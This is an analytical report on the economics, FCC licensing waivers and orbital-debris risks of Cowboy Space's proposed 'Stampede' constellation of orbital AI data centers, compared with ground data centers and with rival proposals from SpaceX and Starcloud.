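The table compares the cost of running one megawatt of chips for five years. Most of the figures scale up 2026 estimates from Nishball and colleagues for 16 NVIDIA B300 GPUs that together draw 30.5 kilowatts. The table discounts later payments to their value on the first day, using the 10.3% annual cost of capital that the study applies to ground data centers.

| Cost for one megawatt | Ground, grid power | Ground, on-site power | Orbit |
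|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, servers and networking | $32.3M | $32.3M | $32.3M |
| Building, power equipment and cooling | $6.3M | $6.3M | none |
| Electricity and upkeep | $3.6M | $5.5M | none |
| Satellite, without chips or launch | none | none | $5.0M |
| Flight operations | none | none | $2.6M |
| Total before launch | $42.2M | $44.1M | $39.9M |

The ground building costs $12.5 million but lasts 15 years, so the table includes only the value of its first five years. Grid electricity costs 8.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chips draw 80% of their maximum power on average, and cooling and power conversion add 35% to that. On-site power costs 14 cents per kilowatt-hour including the generators, which is the middle of the study's range.

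The cost figures for orbit are optimistic. Flight operations costs are based on the low level that Nishball and colleagues expect for a large fleet in the mid-2030s. The $5 million price per satellite depends on assumed mass production, while the study's 2026 prices imply about $49 million. At that higher price, orbit would cost far more than the ground even if launches were free.

The break-even launch price is

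launch price per kilogram = (ground total − orbit total before launch) / satellite mass

For a 22-ton satellite, this gives about $105 per kilogram against grid power and $190 against on-site power. Nishball and colleagues estimate that launching on Falcon 9 now costs $1,400 to $1,800 per kilogram. That is probably closer to SpaceX's own cost than to what customers pay, since its public price for a whole rocket is about $3,400 per kilogram. At $1,500 per kilogram, launching one satellite would cost $33 million, slightly more than its chips.

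A price per kilogram is an imperfect measure for Cowboy Space because its upper stage is part of both the rocket and the satellite, so it is simpler to combine the costs of the two. To match the cost of data centers on the ground, the company would have to build the upper stage, solar wings and radiators, and fly the rocket, for a total of $7 million to $9 million. In 2020, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the cost of a new Falcon 9 upper stage alone at around $10 million.

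### How mass, chip life and failures change the answer

| Case | Break-even against grid power | Break-even against on-site power |
|---|---|---|
| 22 tons, five years | $105/kg | $190/kg |
| 10 tons, five years | $230/kg | $420/kg |
| 15 tons, five years | $155/kg | $280/kg |
| 40 tons, five years | $60/kg | $105/kg |
| 22 tons, three years | none | $50/kg |
| 22 tons, seven years | $200/kg | $310/kg |

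The lightest case comes from van Berkel, who used Musk's claim that a gigawatt of satellites would weigh 10,000 tons, or 10 tons per megawatt. The heaviest is within the range of 34 to 59 tons per megawatt that Turyshev calculated at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory in *Orbital Data Centers* (2026). Every case in the table uses a satellite cost of $5 million, although very light hardware would probably cost more.

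In the rows for three and seven years, the chips are assumed to stay useful for the same time in orbit and on the ground. If they are obsolete after three years, Cowboy Space would lose the value of the whole satellite with them. Orbit would then cost more than a site on the grid even if launches were free.

Chips that fail early in orbit are a bigger problem because they cost much more than everything around them. Nishball and colleagues say that 3 to 6% of GPUs on the ground need a technician's attention each year. If a satellite lost GPUs at that rate, it would do 7 to 14% less computing over five years, a loss of $3 million to $6 million. That is more than the $2.3 million available for launch in the grid comparison.

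Forethought counts a lower cost for chip failures. It assumes that a ground operator would also have to buy replacement chips, so the only extra cost it counts for orbit is the power and cooling equipment that failed chips leave idle. That adds 38% to the cost of the satellite and launch. Even so, the break-even price falls to about $15 per kilogram against grid power and $75 against on-site power.

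Investors may also want a higher return from an unproven business. Nishball and colleagues assume a 15% annual return for early orbital data centers, which would add about $3 million to the cost of financing the chips.

A shortage of computing power would help Cowboy Space. Nishball and colleagues estimate that AI data centers earn $12 million to $13 million per megawatt each year. If a satellite earned that much every year for five years and lost no chips, it could cover its costs at a launch price of about $320 per kilogram, even though a ground data center would be cheaper. This assumes steady revenue, but rents usually fall as chips age.

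### What other estimates found

SpaceX and others often cite $200 per kilogram as the price at which launch costs could stop being the main limit on ambitious space projects. In Google's Suncatcher paper, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the same threshold. They calculated that launching a satellite with Starlink v2's ratio of mass to power at that price would cost about $810 per kilowatt for each year of its life. US data centers spend $570 to $3,000 per kilowatt a year on power. The calculation implies a mass of about 20 tons per megawatt, close to Stampede's target. But the comparison covers only launch and electricity, not the cost of building the satellite, and the researchers say it is not a full economic analysis.

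The paper projects that launch prices could reach $200 per kilogram by about 2035, if they keep falling by 20% each time the total mass launched doubles. That would require SpaceX to launch Starship about 180 times a year. Space Daily's *In July 2026, Cambridge economist Alessio Terzi and colleagues published the largest* (2026) reports a forecast of a slower decline, based on 4,400 rockets flown since 1960. The average price falls from $3,868 per kilogram in 2025 to $273 in 2040 in that forecast.

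Forethought's estimate is among the more favorable to orbital data centers. With launch at $100 per kilogram, Forethought estimates that orbit would cost $35.0 million per megawatt over five years, compared with $37.6 million for a site on the grid. With launch at $250 per kilogram and heavier equipment, orbit would cost $48.2 million. Forethought also estimates that SpaceX could lower its launch cost to about $93 per kilogram if it flew both stages of Starship ten times each, but only to $228 if it reused just the booster. Big Iron is closer to the second case because its upper stage never returns, though that stage would become a satellite for Cowboy Space.

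Nishball and colleagues estimate that computing in 2026 costs $10.91 per GPU-hour in orbit, including spare chips, and $2.49 on the ground. They expect the gap to narrow to about 30% by the early 2030s and close around 2040. Orbital costs come close to ground costs in the early 2030s only in their alternative scenario, where new construction on the ground peaks in 2028. To match ground costs by its date of 2031, Cowboy Space would need a similar peak in ground construction or much faster progress on its own costs.

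Elbert, Werlé and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *Space-Based Data Centers*, a Boston Consulting Group study. They estimate that a data center in orbit costs 2.5 to 3 times as much as one on the ground today. If launch became 67% cheaper and satellites weighed half as much, it would still cost 1.5 times as much with a 10% failure rate and 1.8 times as much with a 30% failure rate. In their most optimistic case, orbit remains 10% more expensive. They still expect orbital data centers to win 10 to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, from customers with a reason to pay more, such as governments that can't let data cross foreign networks.

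Under Turyshev's limit, a company whose satellite weighs 40 tons per megawatt could spend only $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch it. The upper figure assumes that ground infrastructure costs $40 million per megawatt, at least twice what Nishball and colleagues give for sites with their own power.

The main argument for optimism is that reusable rockets may improve faster than these forecasts assume. In The Futurum Group's *Terrestrial Data Centers Are Getting Expensive Enough to Make Space Cheap*, the analyst Brendan Burke says this could happen within five years, and possibly two. SpaceX would benefit first, and Cowboy Space would benefit only if its own rocket improved as quickly, since its satellite can't fly on any other rocket.

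### The money raised and the money needed

The $275 million that Cowboy Space raised in May has to support a rocket, a satellite and a solar cell factory. Data Center Frontier says a new rocket can cost billions of dollars before it flies routinely, but some companies have spent much less. SpaceX developed the first version of Falcon 9 for about $300 million, a figure NASA checked in 2011. That is over $400 million in today's money, and SpaceX had already developed a smaller rocket. Musk later said that making the first stage reusable cost at least another $1 billion. Rocket Lab expected to have spent about $360 million by the end of 2025 on Neutron, a reusable rocket designed to lift 13 tons, and Neutron had not yet flown.

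AST SpaceMobile's deal with Firefly gives a more recent price for part of the work. According to Foust, AST is paying $800 million for the license to make the engines and $250 million for engineering help. Cowboy Space avoids the license fee by designing its own engine, but must pay for development and any failures itself.

Based on these figures, the company might reach a first launch attempt with the $365 million it has raised in total, if it spends as little as SpaceX did and almost nothing goes wrong. It would then need more money for the satellites. At the 2026 prices above, the first satellite would cost about $80 million, including $32 million for chips but excluding the launch. The whole $275 million would cover only the chips for eight satellites. Customers could supply their own chips, or lenders could finance them, but the chips for all 20,000 satellites would still cost about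 $650 billion.

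## The FCC rules the company wants waived

Cowboy Space has asked the FCC to waive seven rules, which the FCC listed when it accepted the application for filing in June. They cover the handling of rival applications, the deadlines for launching satellites, the bond that backs those deadlines, the use of radio for control signals, and the application form. Yaffe's slides mention only the requests on rival applications, deadlines and the bond, which matter most to the company. On 22 July the FCC adopted replacements for most of these rules in the order *Space Modernization for the 21st Century* (2026), but it will announce later when they take effect.

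### The test for a waiver

Section 1.3 of the FCC's regulations lets the agency waive a rule for good cause. SpaceX's *Waiver Requests* (2026), written in support of its own orbital data centers, explains that an applicant has to show that special circumstances justify an exception and that the exception would serve the public interest better than the rule. The FCC can also consider hardship, fairness, and whether a waiver would advance its overall policy.

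The test for waiving a rule comes from *WAIT Radio v. FCC*, a 1969 case about a Chicago radio station that wanted to broadcast at night. The appeals court told the FCC to consider well-supported requests seriously, but warned that applicants face a high hurdle. The FCC must also explain what makes a case special. In 1990 the same court overturned a waiver because the FCC had not done so properly.

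Cowboy Space has a good case for waiving a rule if applying it to Stampede would not serve the rule's purpose. The company bases most of its argument on Stampede's light use of radio.

### Processing rounds

When the FCC accepts an application for an NGSO system, section 25.157(c) normally requires it to open a processing round, in which rivals can apply for the same spectrum by a cut-off date. In recent rounds, they had 90 days. Under section 25.155(b), the FCC compares conflicting applications that arrive in time. The FCC adopted this procedure in 2003, when it expected one NGSO system in a band to keep others from using it. Without the procedure, the first company to apply could have taken the whole band.

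Processing rounds also determine which systems must protect others from interference. Systems in the same round share spectrum equally. If they would interfere with each other and their operators can't agree on a solution, they divide the spectrum. A system from a later round may reduce an earlier system's data throughput by no more than 3% and its availability by no more than 0.4 percentage points. This protection ends after ten years.

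According to New Space Economy, Cowboy Space argues that Stampede would use too little spectrum to exclude anyone. The company has also given up protection from interference, so it has little use for a place in a processing round. The request to waive the round is its strongest. SpaceX's filing cites several similar waivers, including one for Iridium in 2016, and the FCC acknowledged in July that it had regularly waived processing rounds in recent years.

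The best objection is that even occasional radio use adds up across 20,000 satellites. If the company replaced 4,000 satellites a year in a full constellation, and each used radio for a month after launch and another month before disposal, about 670 would be using radio at any time. A software fault that disabled the lasers could add thousands more. The company is required not to cause harmful interference, which addresses most of this concern as long as it can find and stop a faulty transmission quickly.

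Refusing the waiver might not delay Stampede much, because a suitable processing round already exists. The FCC opened a round for frequencies between 10.7 and 30 gigahertz on 5 June, a week before it accepted Cowboy Space's application, and set a cut-off date of 6 July. The Journal of Space Commerce's *FCC Opens Third Spectrum Processing Round for Satellite Broadband Operators* (2026) reports that three operators already had conditional authorizations that placed them in the new rounds. Both of Cowboy Space's bands fall in that range, and its application was on file before the cut-off, so the FCC could consider Stampede alongside those operators.

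### Milestones

Section 25.164(b) requires an NGSO licensee to launch and operate half its satellites within six years of receiving its license and the rest within nine. For Stampede, that means 10,000 satellites in the first six years and another 10,000 in the next three. At one satellite per launch, Cowboy Space would need about 1,700 launches a year for the first six years, ten times Falcon 9's annual record, and 3,300 a year for the next three.

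The task is harder than those averages suggest, because Big Iron is not due to fly until December 2028. If the FCC granted the license in January 2027, the company would have only four years to launch before the first deadline and would need 2,500 launches a year, or nearly seven a day. By the second deadline, in January 2036, every satellite launched before 2031 would also have outlived its five-year working life.

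Under the current rules, a licensee that misses the first deadline keeps the satellites it has in orbit, loses permission to launch the rest, and forfeits its bond. If Big Iron matched Falcon 9's record pace from January 2029, Cowboy Space would have launched 660 satellites by January 2033. Its license would shrink from 20,000 satellites to about 660, and it would have to ask the FCC again before expanding.

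Even Amazon, a much larger company, asked in January 2026 for an extension or waiver of the halfway deadline for its first Leo broadband constellation, according to an FCC (2026) order. Amazon had contracts with several launch companies, while Stampede depends on one rocket that has not flown.

Cowboy Space argues that milestones exist to stop companies from hoarding spectrum, and that Stampede would barely use any. Via Satellite quotes the company as saying the deadlines would mean "artificially forcing deployment based on a regulatory mandate". The company says it could begin service with one satellite and add more as demand grows and technology improves.

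Each Stampede satellite could do useful work by itself, whereas a half-built broadband constellation may be useless because it takes hundreds of satellites in low orbit to give customers a continuous connection. Forcing Cowboy Space to launch thousands more satellites than its customers wanted would waste money and crowd the orbits for no benefit.

But the argument about spectrum leaves out the space that the satellites would occupy. New Space Economy points out that the FCC could agree that Stampede uses little radio spectrum and still treat it as a large physical presence in busy orbits. A license gives no exclusive right to an altitude, but even an unbuilt constellation can affect other companies, because the FCC's debris rules require applicants to identify both planned and working satellites in their orbits that could present a collision risk. A company that wanted a dawn-dusk orbit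 between 700 and 1,000 kilometers might have to plan around thousands of Stampede satellites even if they were never launched.

TechFreedom (2026), a technology policy think tank, calls milestones "a critical first line of defense" against premature, speculative and oversized applications. It mainly objects to companies applying early to gain protection from interference, and Cowboy Space has given up that protection. But the concern about oversized applications still applies, because the company has asked for far more satellites than it could keep in orbit even if it matched Falcon 9's record launch pace.

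A complete waiver could also leave the license with no effective time limit. The FCC generally grants NGSO licenses for 15 years, but under the current rules that period starts only when the operator reports that a satellite is working in orbit. With no milestone, Cowboy Space could keep its license for years without launching anything, although it would have to pay the FCC's annual fees.

The company's statement about starting with one satellite therefore also weakens its request, because if one is enough to begin service, it doesn't need permission for 20,000 at the outset. With a license for 825 satellites, the most that Falcon 9's record pace could sustain, the company would meet both deadlines if launches began on schedule. Alternatively, the FCC could approve the full constellation in stages, releasing each stage once the company had launched most of the previous one. Either approach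 would let Cowboy Space grow with demand without reserving room for satellites it may never build.

### The surety bond

Section 25.165 requires a licensee to post a surety bond, a financial guarantee that pays the US Treasury if the licensee misses a milestone or gives up its license early. For an NGSO system, the required amount is

bond = $1,000,000 + $4,000,000 × D / 2,192

D is the number of days since the grant, up to 2,192 (six years). The bond rises from $1 million to $5 million over that time, which gives a company a reason to surrender a license early if it no longer expects to use it.

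Cowboy Space argues against the bond as it does against the milestones, saying that a company that isn't hoarding spectrum shouldn't have to post a guarantee against hoarding. The argument against a waiver is that the bond is an inexpensive test of whether the company is serious. It would be at most $5 million, or 1.4% of the $365 million the company has raised. That is only $250 per satellite, so the bond would do little to discourage an oversized request. The milestones are the more important safeguard, and the bond would have little to enforce without them.

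### Radio bands and control signals

Section 2.106(a) contains the US table of frequency allocations, which lists the services that may use each radio band. The bands Cowboy Space wants are set aside mainly for satellites that communicate with fixed ground stations. Operators normally send control signals in the same band as the service those signals support. Stampede would have no radio service for customers, which is probably why the company wants a waiver.

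Section 25.202(g)(1) generally requires control signals to be at the edges of a satellite's assigned band. A signal in the middle would divide the remaining spectrum into smaller pieces and make it harder for others to use. Cowboy Space says it needs to move its narrow channels within the band to coordinate with other operators. This is reasonable for a system that has to avoid interfering with others, especially as its widest channel would take up only 2% of either band.

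However, other operators would find it harder to trace interference from a signal that moves. Stampede would also use radio in emergencies, when Cowboy Space would be least willing to turn it off. The FCC could address both problems by requiring the company to share its channel plans and keep someone on duty who can stop transmissions. Some coordination would be necessary anyway, because federal agencies share the band for signals down to Earth. The company has promised that, where the rules require it, it will work with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which manages federal use of spectrum.

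### The Schedule S form

Section 25.114(a)(1) makes Schedule S compulsory. Its standard format lets the FCC and other operators calculate interference without searching through long descriptions.

SpaceX's filing shows that Cowboy Space's complaint about the form has some basis. The form accepts only one fixed set of channels, even if a satellite can change channels, and has no way to link a radio beam to a particular orbit. An apparent software error also prevented SpaceX from entering any channels for signals sent up from the ground. The FCC has largely accepted the point. Under its July order, applicants don't need a waiver to attach information that won't fit the forms, as long as they file everything together.

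The better objection is that the company should supply the missing information even if the form is faulty. It can use attachments to describe a complicated satellite, but it can't give the dimensions or mass of one it hasn't finished designing. Secure World Foundation wants the FCC to deny or defer this waiver, but the FCC could instead accept the attachments and still ask for the missing details.

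### The same case from SpaceX and Starcloud

SpaceX and Starcloud have asked for waivers of the same rules on processing rounds, milestones, bonds and Schedule S. Both say they would use radio only as a backup, avoid interfering with others and claim no protection. Starcloud's *Waiver Requests* closely follows SpaceX's and has many of the same legal citations. Both documents quote the FCC's remark that there is "little benefit to adding the cost of a bond" for systems without priority. In these documents, neither company asks for a waiver of the rules on frequency allocation or the placement of control signals.

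The companies differ more in their evidence that they will build what they propose. SpaceX points to its record of launching satellites quickly. Starcloud cites $13.1 billion in letters of interest from large cloud companies and says it launched its first satellite less than two years after its founding. Cowboy Space had not launched anything when it applied, so it relied more on its funding and plans as evidence.

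An applicant needs special circumstances to get a waiver, and these are harder to show when three companies say their lasers make the same rules unsuitable. If that is true of orbital data centers in general, changing the rules makes more sense than repeatedly granting the same exceptions.

### What the July 2026 order changes

The order replaces Part 25, the FCC's satellite rules, with a new Part 100. The FCC will presume that an application serves the public interest if it complies with the new rules, and will concentrate on anything that doesn't comply, including waiver requests.

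Processing rounds will become voluntary. The FCC will open them every year from 1 January to 31 October, initially in four groups of bands that include the one Stampede would use. A company that stays out gets no priority and has to operate compatibly with existing and future systems. The FCC had first proposed to put every system of 200 or more satellites using an eligible band into a round, which would have included Stampede. Cowboy Space wrote to the FCC on 15 July, a week before the vote, and the FCC cites that letter when it explains that a system's size and design will not determine whether it goes into a round.

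Only companies in a processing round will need a bond. It will start at $10 million and fall to zero as they launch 90% of their satellites. Amazon had calculated that the FCC's original proposal would require a bond of $135 million for 15,000 satellites. At the same rate, Stampede would have needed $180 million, about half of what Cowboy Space has raised.

The FCC kept milestones for systems outside a round but made them much looser, matching those of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates radio use. The table shows what they would require of Stampede if the FCC granted its license in January 2027 and launches began two years later. The table counts every satellite launched, even those that have stopped working.

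| Milestone | Years after grant | Satellites required | Average launches a year from January 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rules, first half | 6 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Current rules, all | 9 | 20,000 | 2,860 |
| New rules, first satellite | 7 | 1 | less than 1 |
| New rules, 10% | 9 | 2,000 | 290 |
| New rules, 50% | 12 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| New rules, all | 14 | 20,000 | 1,670 |

Cowboy Space could meet the seven-year deadline with a single satellite that worked for 90 days in a row. The next deadline, 2,000 satellites by January 2036, would still be very difficult to meet. At Falcon 9's record pace, the company would have launched 1,155 by then, and it would lose permission for those it had not launched. Amazon had suggested that the FCC adopt the ITU's gentler penalty, which reduces a system that misses the 10% milestone to ten times the number of satellites deployed, but the FCC declined.

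This part of the order weakens the company's case for a complete waiver. SpaceX and Starcloud noted that the FCC had proposed to exempt systems outside a processing round from milestones and bonds. The FCC ultimately removed the bond but kept the milestones, so that companies in shared bands would not hold back others by failing to launch. Cowboy Space now has to explain why Stampede should have no deadline when the FCC has just set easier ones for systems without priority.

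Some critics think the new milestones are already too loose. TechFreedom (2026) warned in January that relaxing them would invite speculative applications and spectrum hoarding. The satellite operator Viasat argued that companies would ask for more satellites than they could launch. The FCC replied that this matters less outside a round, where an operator has no priority to exploit, and that annual fees discourage it. Those points address the concern about spectrum better than the problem of crowded orbits.

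The order also creates conditional grants, which let the FCC approve a system before the company has completed every step. One kind, which suits Cowboy Space's unfinished design, lets an applicant receive a license before submitting its debris-prevention plan if it certifies that the finished satellites will meet all relevant standards. The applicant has to submit the plan at least six months before joining a satellite to its rocket, and can't launch until the FCC approves the plan. The milestone deadlines are counted from the conditional grant.

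NASA warned that reviewing debris plans so late could make design changes harder. The deadline would also be hard to apply to Stampede because the satellite is part of the rocket, so there may be no clear moment when the company joins the two. The FCC would probably have to set a different deadline, such as six months before the company assembles the first upper stage.

### Which rules will apply to Stampede

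The order covers pending applications, but only once the new rules take effect. Greenberg Traurig's *FCC Space Modernization Series Part 1*, a law firm's summary from August 2026, described them as not yet in force. If the FCC decides on Stampede before the effective date, it will use Part 25, and all the waivers will matter. If it decides later, it will generally use Part 100, under which Cowboy Space would not need the waivers on processing rounds, the bond and the form, but would still need one to avoid milestones altogether.

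A company with a pending application will have a grace period to add information the new rules require, without a new round of public comment. The faster processing deadlines won't apply to pending applications. The FCC may let some companies withdraw their applications and file again under Part 100, but it would not refund their fees.

An early decision could put Cowboy Space at a disadvantage. The FCC will generally let existing licensees outside a processing round switch to the new milestones, but not those whose licenses included a waiver of the processing round rules. If Cowboy Space received that waiver under Part 25 but not the milestone waiver, it could be held to the six- and nine-year deadlines. The FCC can make exceptions case by case, so the company would be wise to ask for the new milestones as a condition of any early grant.

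### The dispute over the FCC's authority

Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, and Zoe Lofgren, its senior Democrat, raised concerns about the order in letters to the FCC in February and again on 21 July, the day before the vote. The dispute is about how much control the law gives a communications regulator over what companies do in space.

FCC chairman Brendan Carr (2026) replied on 31 July that, after their February letters, the agency had revised the order to set out the legal limits of its review. He said its authority covers four subjects: harmful interference, efficient use of spectrum, foreign ownership and orbital debris. Congress expressly gave the FCC power over the first three. For debris, Carr relied on the FCC's position since 2004 that, as part of managing spectrum, it can adopt debris rules to protect communications equipment in space.

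That reasoning is weakest for a system like Stampede, which would hardly use radio. Cowboy Space cites its light use of spectrum as a reason to waive the milestones, but the same fact could support the argument that the FCC has little authority to regulate its orbits. Carr's list also doesn't include the reservation of orbital space, so the FCC would have to connect any objection to that practice to debris or spectrum. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, which makes a legal challenge riskier for the FCC.

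If the FCC lost its power over debris, no other agency would be ready to take over the whole job. The Commerce Department's Office of Space Commerce has proposed certifying new kinds of space missions, but certification would be voluntary.

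## Collisions, disposal, reentry and brightness

Stampede's light use of radio helps its case for waivers but doesn't reduce the physical risks. Cowboy Space wants to put satellites of 20 tons or more into the part of low Earth orbit with the most old debris. Any that failed there could stay in orbit for decades or centuries. At full size, the constellation would also send far more metal into the upper atmosphere each year than meteoroids do.

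### How long dead satellites stay up

Thin air slows every satellite in low Earth orbit and eventually brings it down unless an engine keeps it up. The air at 1,000 kilometers is about a twelfth as dense as at 700 kilometers, so it slows satellites much less. The European Space Agency lost contact in 2012 with Envisat, an eight-ton satellite about 770 kilometers up, and expects it to stay in orbit for about 150 years.

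A dead satellite in a circular orbit loses altitude at the rate

rate of descent = ρ × (C × A / m) × a × v

Here ρ is the density of the air, C is a drag coefficient of about 2.2, A is the area facing the airflow, m is the satellite's mass, a is its distance from Earth's center, and v is its speed. A satellite with a large area for its mass comes down sooner, so Stampede's wings would speed the descent. A 22-ton satellite that failed with its wings and radiators open would present about 2,000 square meters on average as it tumbled, about nine times as much per kilogram as an ordinary satellite. If it failed before opening them, it would present only about 80 square meters.

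The table gives rough times to fall from each altitude, using a standard model of the atmosphere at average solar activity.

| Starting altitude | Ordinary satellite | Stampede satellite, wings open | Stampede satellite, wings closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 km | 50 years | 6 years | 150 years |
| 850 km | 330 years | 35 years | 900 years |
| 1,000 km | 1,200 years | 135 years | 3,500 years |

These times could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because the upper atmosphere swells when the Sun is active and shrinks when it is quiet. Starcloud calculated in its *Orbital Debris Assessment Report (ODAR)* that one of its satellites, which also have a large area for their size, would take 16.2 years to fall from 850 kilometers.

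The worst case is a satellite that never opens its wings. Cowboy Space could reduce that risk by starting each satellite in a lower orbit and raising it only after it passed its checks, as Starcloud plans to do. New Space Economy reports that the company has requested authority to operate while its satellites move to their final orbits, so the application would allow this approach.

### How crowded the band is

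In 2007, China destroyed one of its own weather satellites in a weapons test at an altitude of about 860 kilometers, leaving more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track. Two years later, a working Iridium satellite and a dead Russian one collided at about 790 kilometers, adding roughly 2,000 more. About 20 rocket stages from the Soviet era and later, each weighing around nine tons, orbit near 840 kilometers.

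Very roughly 3,000 tracked objects are between 800 and 900 kilometers at any time, or one for every 22 million cubic kilometers. That sounds sparse, but they cross a satellite's path at around 10 kilometers a second. The expected number of hits is

hits per year = n × v × A × 31.6 million

n is the number of objects per cubic kilometer, v is their speed relative to the satellite in kilometers a second, and A is the satellite's area in square kilometers. The last figure is the number of seconds in a year. For a dead Stampede satellite with open wings at 850 kilometers, the result is about 0.03, or a 3% chance each year. Most hits would go through the thin wings. The chance of a hit on the stage itself is about 0.1% a year.

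A hit on the stage could be very serious. NASA's standard breakup model estimates the number of fragments as

N = 0.1 × M^0.75 × L^−1.71

M is the mass in kilograms and L is the smallest fragment size counted, in meters. A 22-ton satellite would break into about 9,000 pieces larger than 10 centimeters. The G7 science academies count 28,000 objects that large in orbit today, according to *Petition to Initiate Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement on Orbital Data Center Applications* (2026), which DarkSky International and two other groups sent to the FCC. By NASA's usual threshold, an object of about 18 kilograms would have enough energy to cause such a breakup.

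Stampede would also share the band with its rivals. SpaceX's *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) gives a representative layout for its million satellites, with four groups between 686 and 1,002 kilometers, almost exactly Stampede's range. The layout leaves a gap between 744 and 946 kilometers, and Cowboy Space's four sample satellites, at 830 to 860 kilometers, are inside it. If SpaceX keeps to this layout, the gap would be the natural place for Stampede, but it is also where the old debris is densest. Spread evenly across the gap, 20,000 satellites would average about 100 per kilometer of altitude, compared with roughly 30 tracked objects per kilometer there now.

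### What the company promises and what the rules require

New Space Economy describes the safety commitments in the Technical Annex. They largely repeat the limits in the FCC's rules. The FCC carried those limits over into its July order with some changes.

| Subject | Cowboy Space's commitment | FCC's new rules, for each satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Small debris or a meteoroid disables the satellite and prevents disposal | 0.01 or less | 0.01 or less |
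| Collision with an object of 10 cm or more | Under 0.001, counted as zero while the satellite can maneuver effectively | 0.001 or less, counted the same way |
| Stored energy | Removed at end of life | Removed at end of life |
| Deliberate release of debris | None in normal operation | Covered in the required debris plan |
| Time to leave orbit | Comply with FCC rules | Within five years of the end of the mission |
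| Chance of successful disposal | Comply with FCC rules | 0.9 or more |
| Chance that falling fragments injure or kill someone | Comply with FCC rules | 1 in 10,000 or less |

Removing stored energy means emptying the fuel and pressure tanks and discharging the batteries so that a dead satellite can't explode. The casualty limit applies to fragments that land with more than 15 joules of energy, about as much as a one-kilogram weight dropped from 1.5 meters.

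The small-debris commitment may be hard to meet. The G7 academies estimate that half a million marble-sized pieces of debris are in orbit. These are generally too small to track, so a satellite can't dodge them. If they are spread across altitudes the way larger objects are, the stage of a satellite at 850 kilometers would have about a 10% chance of being hit in five years. To stay under 1%, Cowboy Space would need enough shielding and spare equipment for the satellite to survive nine out of ten such hits.

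Whether the fleet meets the limit for collisions with large objects depends on how many satellites fail in orbit. A dead satellite at 850 kilometers, with a 3% chance of collision per year, would reach the limit of 0.001 in about 12 days. If 1% of the fleet failed at that altitude, and half of those satellites were hit as their orbits decayed, the average collision probability for all satellites would be 0.005, five times the limit.

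The disposal rule is looser than it may appear. The new rules require applicants to certify only that the probability of successful disposal is at least 0.9. The older Part 25 rules, which Starcloud quotes, set the same minimum but add a goal of 0.99 or better for large systems. The FCC also made an exception to the five-year disposal deadline for satellites that suffer a catastrophic failure.

NASA suggested requiring satellites in large constellations to use engines to leave orbit, and to remain able to avoid collisions until they burn up or reach a very low altitude, such as 250 kilometers. The FCC said it was too early for such a rule because nobody had defined a large constellation, and asked for further comment. It did require safety reports every six months, covering close approaches, satellites removed from service, and reentries.

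### Secure World Foundation's objection

In comments dated 10 July 2026, the Secure World Foundation argued that limiting the risk from each satellite does not keep the total risk of a very large constellation low. It cited a 99% success rate for disposal, a 1-in-1,000 chance of collision, and a 1-in-10,000 chance of a casualty. The table scales these figures to the full constellation and to 825 satellites, the most that Cowboy Space could keep in orbit at Falcon 9's record launch rate.

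| Outcome if every satellite is exactly at the limit | 825 satellites | 20,000 satellites |
|---|---|---|
| Failed disposals | 8 | 200 |
| Mass left in orbit | about 180 tons | 4,000 to 5,000 tons |
| Collisions with large objects | 0.8 | 20 |
| Casualties on the ground | 0.08 | 2 |

These figures cover one five-year generation of satellites. They show the most harm a fully compliant constellation could cause, and a careful operator should do better than the minimum on every line. The G7 academies count about 10,000 tons of debris already in orbit, so 200 dead satellites would add 40 to 50% to that mass. At the new rules' minimum disposal success probability of 0.9, failed disposals would rise to 2,000.

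The foundation's other main objection is that Cowboy Space has promised to comply without showing how. It quotes the company's promise that it "will assess and limit the probability" of its satellites becoming a source of debris, and says the rules call for a numerical assessment, which the application lacks. The criticism is fair, though the unfinished design makes such an assessment difficult.

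The foundation asked the FCC to do four things:

- treat the application as a precedent rather than a routine request, and grant none of the waivers until it can judge the risks at full scale
- require an analysis of collisions, disposal and radio interference for the system as a whole
- authorize the constellation in phases, with strict reporting and performance benchmarks before each expansion
- open a separate inquiry into the wider effects of very large constellations

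The inquiry would also cover airspace closures for launches, pollution from launches and reentries, and effects on astronomy. The foundation accepts that some of these issues may be outside the FCC's authority, so it wants NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Office of Space Commerce to take part. It also warns that other countries are considering constellations of similar size and may follow the American example.

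Phased approval is the most practical of these ideas, but evidence about disposal would arrive slowly. To be 95% confident that at least 99% of disposals succeed, the FCC would need to see about 300 successful disposals in a row. If launches began in January 2029 at Falcon 9's record pace, Cowboy Space would launch its 300th satellite in late 2030 and retire it in late 2035. So the FCC would have to rely on earlier signs, such as how many satellites lost control or used up their backup thrusters.

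### The case for active avoidance

Operators answer that these calculations leave out their ability to steer satellites. SpaceX says it has only one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation, and accuses competitors of assuming unrealistic failure rates to inflate the risk. Starcloud plans to move a satellite whenever the chance of a collision exceeds 1 in 100,000, rather than the recommended 1 in 10,000. It is aiming for more than 99.9% successful disposals. At 99.9%, 20,000 Stampede satellites would leave 20 dead ones, compared with 200 at 99%.

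SpaceX's record is strong evidence that good design and constant tracking work for a very large fleet, but it is weaker evidence about Stampede. Most Starlink satellites fly at around 550 kilometers or lower, where a dead one falls within a few years, which helps keep SpaceX's count of inactive satellites down. Dead satellites would not fall as quickly from Cowboy Space's orbits at 850 kilometers, and its satellites would be far larger and less proven.

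Steering doesn't reduce the risk to zero either. Under the guideline that Starcloud quotes, an effective maneuver cuts the chance of collision to about 3 in a million. If each of 20,000 satellites had to dodge ten times a year, they would make a million maneuvers in five years, and the remaining risks would add up to about three collisions. Starcloud's target of 1 in a million would reduce the total to about one.

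### Bringing down 20 tons safely

Most satellites break up and largely burn as they fall, so operators often let them come down wherever drag takes them. A Stampede satellite would be hard to dispose of this way because so much of it could reach the ground. NASA's method for estimating the danger is

expected casualties = D × the sum of (0.6 + √A)² for all fragments

D is the average number of people per square meter under the orbit, and A is the area of each surviving fragment in square meters. The 0.6 allows for the size of a person. For a near-polar orbit, D is about 13 people per square kilometer, so the sum must stay below about 8 square meters to keep the risk below 1 in 10,000. A fragment half a meter across adds 1.2 square meters, so seven of them would exceed the limit.

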